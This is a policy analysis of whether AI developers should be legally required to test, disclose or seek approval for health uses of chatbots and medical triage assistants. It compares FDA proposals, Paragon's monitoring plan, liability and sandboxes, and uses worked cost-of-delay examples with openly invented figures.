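The FDA has proposed only a voluntary master file, so the developer behind the triage assistant could decline to submit one. A legislature could instead require developers to run tests and keep the results, require them to also send the results to regulators, product makers or the public, or forbid release until a regulator approves the model. Most objections to mandatory duties concern approval and are much weaker against a duty to test and disclose.

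### Arguments for compulsion

The most common reason for demanding evidence before release is that some harm can't be undone. If a chatbot tells a woman with a heart attack to rest at home, she may die, and correcting the model next month will not help her. The best reply is that delay can also kill, because a man may die while a tool that would have sent him to hospital is still waiting for approval. Irreversibility therefore doesn't settle whether the duties should be mandatory without some estimate of how many people would die with and without them.

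Competition is a stronger argument for making the duties mandatory. Suppose two developers finish similar chatbots in the same month. One spends six months testing its chatbot for health uses, and the other releases immediately. By the time the careful developer is ready, its rival may have most of the users. A mandatory duty takes away the reward for skipping the tests.

In its October 2026 letter to the FDA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that a poorly calibrated framework could discourage investment and cause the United States to lose its lead in medical AI to competitors with more suitable rules. It is reasonable to worry about where companies will build their models, but the concern is less convincing when applied to unfair competition for American patients, because foreign developers would have to meet the same duty to serve them.

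Voluntary disclosure has also been limited. Public summaries of American devices rarely name a foundation model, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to tell it more. Several of the largest developers signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice as a way to meet a legal duty, so their signing is weak evidence of what they would disclose without one.

Making disclosure mandatory doesn't guarantee openness. Coleman and Pencina (2025) point out in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, that one of the FDA's own reporting programmes kept many adverse events involving devices hidden from the public until 2019. A law that requires disclosure also has to specify who may read the results.

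The last argument is that the seller should have to prove its product safe. The WHO applies this argument to foundation models in health care, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* applies it to foundation models in general. The paper, which draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, concludes that these models are at least as complex as medical devices in the FDA's highest-risk class, and more novel. It recommends requiring approval for the model and, in high-risk areas, a second approval for the application, so the triage assistant would need both.

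The paper expressly excludes the regulation of AI in medicine, so it is better evidence for the general principle than for any particular medical test. The principle has a practical basis, because the developer has the model, the training records and the money to run tests, while a patient has none of these.

Critics can reply that nobody could prove a general chatbot safe for every health question, so a developer required to do so could never release one. Limiting the duty to named uses and groups of patients avoids this problem.

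### Arguments against compulsion

Some failures appear only in use. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA said that generative devices may have a range of inputs and outputs too large to test. Coleman and Pencina add that some devices change gradually as their data changes, or fail so irregularly that a reviewer would probably see nothing wrong. This is a good argument for monitoring, but a weak one for dropping premarket tests. If an afternoon of testing can show that a triage assistant misses strokes, hospitals shouldn't have to discover it while treating patients. Coleman and Pencina also call premarket validation "still necessary".

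Fixed costs are a more serious objection. Suppose the evidence for one model costs $3 million. A developer with 300 million users would pay one cent per user, while one with 30,000 users would pay $100. *Safe before sale* concedes that high compliance costs could reduce the number of developers and benefit large companies. It suggests giving smaller companies with fewer users lighter requirements and help with compliance.

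Each of a small chatbot's 30,000 users is in as much danger as a user of a larger one, so lighter requirements should first reduce the breadth of the evidence. A small developer could test emergencies and suicide risk before release, then add other uses as its user numbers grew. The requirements should also increase gradually. The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries between risk categories encourage companies to design around them, and a threshold of exactly one million users would have the same effect.

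People will also use general models for health whatever the rule requires. If a strict duty makes the main chatbots refuse medical questions, some users will download a model or switch to one from a developer that ignores the rule, and they might get worse advice than before. The size of this risk depends on how many people would switch. Most people probably wouldn't install a model on their own computer to ask a medical question, but switching to another website takes seconds. A duty that leaves developers a practical way to keep answering is therefore safer than one that makes refusal the easiest way to comply.

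The remaining objection to mandatory duties is that the science of testing is immature. Researchers still disagree about how to score a medical conversation, and a bad model can score well on a bad test. That is a good reason not to fix permanent pass marks, but developers should still have to share their results, since outsiders can't improve a test whose results they never see. Governments also regulated medicines before the science was finished. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the FDA's standards for review developed alongside new methods of experiment.

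### When approval regulation works

Approval regulation is the strictest way to make the duties mandatory. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, defines it as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to experiment on a new product before marketing it, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may sell it. Both the experiment and the decision are essential, so a licence that anyone can get by filling in a form doesn't qualify, and neither does a required test whose result can't block a sale.

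The veto changes how firms behave long before the regulator makes a decision. A regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the firm needs to convince itself, so the firm runs more experiments. A drug company also earns most from its newest products and expects to need approval for the next one, so it has a reason to behave well now. That incentive might be even stronger for model developers, because they release new models every few months.

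But the system depends on conditions that drugs mostly meet. The regulator must be able to identify the product, its maker, and the harms to look for, and preferably estimate how likely those harms are. Liver damage is a good example, since many drugs strain the liver and researchers have established ways to measure the damage. Formal models of approval also usually assume that the regulator can see all the firm's experiments.

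Carpenter wrote about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, in an essay he marked as preliminary, and he doubted that these conditions would hold. Developers may find it hard to define the product, people may build models where no regulator can see them, and nobody may be able to put a probability on the worst outcomes. Applying his conditions to health care gives more mixed results:

| What approval needs | New drug | Triage assistant | General chatbot | Downloadable model |
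| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A product that stays the same | The molecule does | Yes, if its maker fixes the version of every part | It may change every few months | The original does, but people modify copies |
| A known company | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the popular ones | Often only the original developer |
| Harms that people can list and count | Mostly | Mostly, such as missed emergencies | Only for named uses | Only for named uses |
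| Experiments the regulator can see | Trials under its rules | Trials with hospitals | Whatever the developer must disclose | Tests before publication, but few afterwards |

Approval therefore suits the triage assistant fairly well. For a general chatbot, a regulator could approve specific claims, such as "tested for chest pain in English-speaking adults", but approving the whole model for "health" would imply more than anyone could check. Approval suits downloadable models least once people start modifying them.

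The last row of the table also matters for the order in which a government introduces duties. A regulator that sees only the results a developer chooses to submit can refuse approval but has little basis for deciding whether to. Compulsory disclosure should therefore come before compulsory approval, or at least at the same time.

### Paragon's case for targeted monitoring

Coleman and Pencina would focus most of the new effort on the period after release. They worry that a heavy-handed response to unpredictable AI could keep lifesaving devices from patients and raise costs even where varying output is harmless. Under their proposal, a device would get extra monitoring only if its output is unpredictable and a mistake could cause meaningful harm. Ordinary device rules would apply to all other devices.

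The monitoring takes two forms. If a device's basic design is stable but its output may shift as it analyses new data, the hospital or manufacturer periodically repeats the tests from the original review. If the results stay stable, the intervals lengthen, for example from one month to two and then four. If variation is part of the design, as with language models, hospitals instead collect data on errors, safety events and signs of decline during use. Each hospital would share only anonymous totals with a registry, which would compare them across hospitals and send alerts to the FDA, the manufacturer and the hospitals.

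Such a registry could be very useful for the triage assistant. A single hospital might not investigate two missed heart attacks, but a registry combining reports from 40 such hospitals would show 80, which would prompt an investigation. Repeating old tests also takes little effort, though it can't reveal a failure that those tests never covered.

A bigger problem is that Coleman and Pencina define unpredictability as producing different outputs from identical inputs, which leaves out errors that a model makes consistently. Extra monitoring should depend on how much harm an error could do, whether or not the error is consistent.

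They also want participation to be voluntary and expect companies to join because failures lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. That will persuade some companies, but a registry can also produce the evidence that a patient's lawyer needs, and the maker of a bad product has the most to lose from that evidence. The registry also would not cover chatbots that people use at home.

### What a delay costs

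Whether review before release saves lives depends partly on how long a bad tool would otherwise stay in use. In a simple example with invented numbers, a good tool prevents 200 serious harms a month, a bad one causes 600, and a new tool has a 20 percent chance of being bad. A review takes six months and is always correct.

If the tool has to wait for review, patients lose the benefit of a good tool for six months:

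0.8 × 200 × 6 = 960 expected harms

If the developer releases it immediately, the expected cost is

0.2 × 600 = 120 harms for each month that a bad tool goes undetected

Review therefore wins only if it would take more than 960 / 120 = 8 months to detect a bad tool and withdraw it. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Expected harms from waiting | Harms avoided per month of non-detection | Review wins if detection takes more than |
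| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 960 | 120 | 8 months |
| Review takes 3 months | 480 | 120 | 4 months |
| 10% chance of a bad tool | 1,080 | 60 | 18 months |
| 40% chance of a bad tool | 720 | 240 | 3 months |
| A bad tool causes 1,800 harms a month | 960 | 360 | 2.7 months |
| Review misses one bad tool in five | 960 | 96 | 10 months |
| An older tool already prevents 150 harms a month | 240 | 150 | 1.6 months |

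The last row is probably the most realistic for a large developer. When a company replaces a chatbot that people already use, a delay deprives patients only of the improvement, which here would prevent 50 more harms a month. A bad replacement does more damage than in the original example, because patients also lose the old tool, which prevented 150 harms a month. The argument that delay causes deaths is therefore strongest for the first useful tool in a field and weakest for the next version of a popular model.

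Detection time varies even more than the other numbers. If hospitals report outcomes for every patient, they may notice a bad triage assistant within weeks. Harm from a general chatbot is harder to notice. If 30 million people use it for health questions and it causes 600 serious harms a month, that is one for every 50,000 users. Most of the people harmed would have been ill anyway, their families may never see the conversation, and their doctors may not ask about it. The harm could easily go undetected for more than eight months. If anyone can download a harmful model, it may never leave circulation, even after somebody detects the fault.

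The example counts a harm that a tool causes the same as one it fails to prevent. Someone who thinks causing harm is twice as bad would put the original break-even point at four months. The example also assumes that the chance of a bad tool is the same with or without compulsory review. If Carpenter is right that a veto makes firms experiment more, fewer bad tools would reach the regulator.

The six months may be too long as well. Carpenter says the main cost of approval comes from the experiments the firm must run, not from the agency's decision. A developer could run many of those experiments while still finishing the model. Hiring more reviewers would help less than letting developers agree on a test plan early.

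### The comments to the FDA

The FDA's August 2026 paper asked 26 questions, by Lenz's count, and received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) describes the commenters as patients, health care providers and medical technology firms. The agency had asked about a voluntary file, so anyone who wanted a mandatory one had to go beyond the question.

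Health care providers have the clearest interest in something stronger. Vaidya reports that some provider groups want technology companies held responsible, but they can do little to hold a model developer responsible if it is allowed to keep its test results private. A duty on product makers alone might also satisfy these groups, so their position doesn't amount to a demand for a compulsory file. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, which is compatible with either version.

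The Chamber's letter draws on feedback from foundation model providers as well as device makers and health systems. The Chamber supports rigorous evaluation and the FDA's idea of rating devices by two kinds of risk, but objects to a high rating automatically triggering a particular type of review. It also asks the FDA not to assume that a function is riskier because patients use it directly. It points out that a tool for gathering information for a patient's next appointment is very different from one that recommends an immediate change of medication.

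That is true of those two tools, but given how badly lay people did with chatbots in the Oxford study, it seems sensible to start with the presumption and let companies rebut it. The Chamber's request for clear criteria and worked examples is more convincing, because without them two companies could rate the same device differently.

Model developers have supported regulation in general terms, but disagreement starts when a law would impose a specific duty. Carpenter quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling Congress in 2023 that it was "essential to develop regulations that incentivize AI safety". That same year, Microsoft asked for exemptions from the Parliament's draft.

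The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for robust monitoring afterwards, according to Covington (2026). Lenz observes that the agency's device centre has been reluctant to do so. The monitoring could include repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review real conversations, and checking for declining performance, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

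An earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices in use shows what could go wrong with such a trade. Healthcare Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, while medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for reporting. Device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules, and industry groups opposed universal monitoring requirements. 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association asked the agency to focus on higher-risk devices and address the lack of resources at rural and safety-net hospitals.

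Patients could therefore lose protection both before and after release. The FDA might relax its pre-release requirements, then find that manufacturers resist the monitoring and hospitals can't afford it. If the agency does accept weaker evidence, it should make the approval expire unless the monitoring data arrives. For the triage assistant, hospitals could be required to sign reporting agreements before the first patient uses it, and the company could lose permission to operate after 90 days without outcome data.

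The industry already preferred existing rules before the 2026 paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the device lobby AdvaMed thought the FDA already had sufficient powers, while the American College of Radiology said the agency's pathways needed updating. In an earlier letter, available on its site, the Consumer Technology Association also accepted that the existing rules would need adapting but opposed overly restrictive requirements.

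A compulsory file for developers that sell no device would probably need a new law. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority even over devices, when those devices can do a doctor's work.

### Liability, sandboxes and other alternatives

A government that doesn't want compulsory duties has at least five other options:

| Alternative | Main strength | Main weakness | Does it protect someone using a chatbot at home? |
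| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | No waiting before release | Few injured patients can prove their case | Only if they can connect the injury to the advice |
| Monitoring with recall | Finds failures that tests miss | Patients reveal the failure by getting hurt | Rarely, because nobody records what happened |
| Staged release | Allows a fair comparison | Delays a good tool for most people | Yes, if the developer follows up its users |
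| Regulatory sandbox | Lets the regulator learn from real use | Covers a few volunteers | Not unless the developer takes part |
| Purchasing conditions | Needs no new law | Depends on the buyer's bargaining power | No |

**Liability** makes companies pay for harm after it occurs but lets them decide how to prevent it. Coleman and Pencina expect it to strongly motivate the makers of opaque AI devices. Under American law, a manufacturer may escape some liability if it disclosed a device's risks to a clinician who then chose it for the patient. Coleman and Pencina argue that this rule would not protect the maker of a complex system whose risks the clinician can't fully assess.

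But liability only works well if injured people sue and win. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot causes 100 injuries, each doing $1 million of harm, and five patients win their cases. The company pays $5 million for $100 million of harm, so it would lose money by spending $20 million on tests that prevented all the injuries. *Safe before sale* recommends clarifying the law so that companies along the supply chain each bear a proportionate share of liability. Compulsory testing would also help, because a patient's lawyer could use the results to find out whether the developer knew about the fault.

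**Monitoring with recall** is the best of these options for slow or rare failures in hospital products. It requires a power to act, and *Safe before sale* recommends compelling developers, deployers and model-hosting sites to restrict, suspend or retire harmful models. The paper also recommends an easy way for users to report serious risks and an ombudsman to record complaints. These would help with chatbots used at home, though people can only report advice that they know was wrong.

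**Staged release** is worthwhile mainly because the people who don't have the tool yet provide a comparison with those who do. It also exposes fewer people to the risk, but in the original example a new tool is expected to prevent 160 harms a month and cause 120, so withholding it leads to more harm on average than releasing it.

Suppose the developer gives it to 10 percent of patients for two months and compares them with the rest, which is enough to identify a bad tool. The expected cost is

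(0.8 × 200 × 0.9 × 2) + (0.2 × 600 × 0.1 × 2) = 288 + 24 = 312 harms

That is much less than the 960 from a six-month review, or the 1,200 from an immediate release whose problems take ten months to become visible. But if the comparison took six months, the total would rise to 936, and staging would be barely better than review. A developer that releases a model to a few users and waits for complaints delays the full release without making the comparison.

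Regulatory sandboxes such as the MHRA's AI Airlock suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which tests to require. *Safe before sale* suggests considering sandbox tests in real-world conditions as part of the approval process, not as a replacement for it. Companies that volunteer for a sandbox may be unusually careful, so their good results don't show that other companies need no rules.

**Purchasing conditions** could take effect soonest. A group of hospitals can refuse to buy a triage assistant unless the contract guarantees test results, notice of model changes and the right to switch it off. A large developer might accept those terms from a national health service but not from a rural hospital. Suppliers would also have to answer hundreds of different questionnaires if every hospital wrote its own. Hospitals could avoid both problems by agreeing on one list of conditions and negotiating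 together.

Lawsuits, hospital purchasing and registries work better when testing is compulsory, because all three depend on knowing what the developer found before release. Carpenter makes a similar argument about regulation in general, noting that approval exists alongside liability and other rules in many fields and that the case for one doesn't rule out the others.

### Starting with a duty that can expire

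A legislature could choose something between voluntary files and a full approval system. Carpenter thinks that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, and that regulators would learn by trying parts of an approval system first. Health care seems a good place for such a trial because people can count many of the harms.

For general models, the first compulsory duty could be to test and publish the results, and the regulator would have no power to block a release that meets this duty. The rule could read, "At least 30 days before releasing a model for which health use is reasonably foreseeable, the developer shall publish the results of independent tests on the health uses that the regulator has listed. This duty expires after three years unless the legislature renews it." Products such as the triage assistant would still need approval under device law.

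In the original example, a one-month delay leads to 160 expected harms. Suppose outsiders spot half of the bad tools in that month and public pressure makes the developers hold them back. The duty would then prevent 60 expected harms for each month that a bad tool would otherwise have gone undetected, so it would prevent more harm than it caused if detection usually took longer than about 2.7 months. If developers ignored the bad results and released anyway, the legislature would have a strong reason to add a veto.

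The regulator should spend the three years replacing the invented numbers with real ones. It would need to record how many models failed a test, how many of those the developers fixed or withheld, how long the duty delayed each release, and how long people took to find faults the tests had missed.
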